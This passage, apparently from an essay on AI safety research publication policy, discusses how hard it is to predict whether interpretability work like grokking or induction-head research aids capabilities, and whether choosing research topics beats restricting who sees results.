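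A good reviewer therefore has to know what problems architecture designers are currently struggling with. The designers know this best, but private circulation is partly meant to keep such findings from them. A safety organisation could ask a former designer or someone it trusts at a capabilities lab, though this risks spreading the idea.

Even specialists find these effects hard to predict. In April 2023, Nanda wrote that it would be surprising if the grokking research proved directly useful for capabilities. Yet the Hyena team had credited work on grokking in a blog post the month before. This credit is weak evidence of influence, but few people would have expected architecture designers to mention grokking.

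Nanda thinks choosing what to research matters more than choosing who sees it. In his view, if a project would do harm once published, researchers should probably have worked on something with a clearer benefit for alignment. Stephen Casper similarly thinks it is often best to avoid work that is too risky to publish, and that anyone who does it should have no financial stake in the results. Ren and colleagues would rather see researchers work on problems that scale will not solve than on safety properties that improve anyway as models get larger.

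Choosing topics this way avoids the problem of keeping secrets, but it requires even more foresight than deciding whether to publish, because a reviewer can at least read a finished paper. When Anthropic's researchers began studying toy transformers, they did not know that they would find induction heads. A rule strict enough to prevent that discovery would have prohibited studying toy transformers at all.
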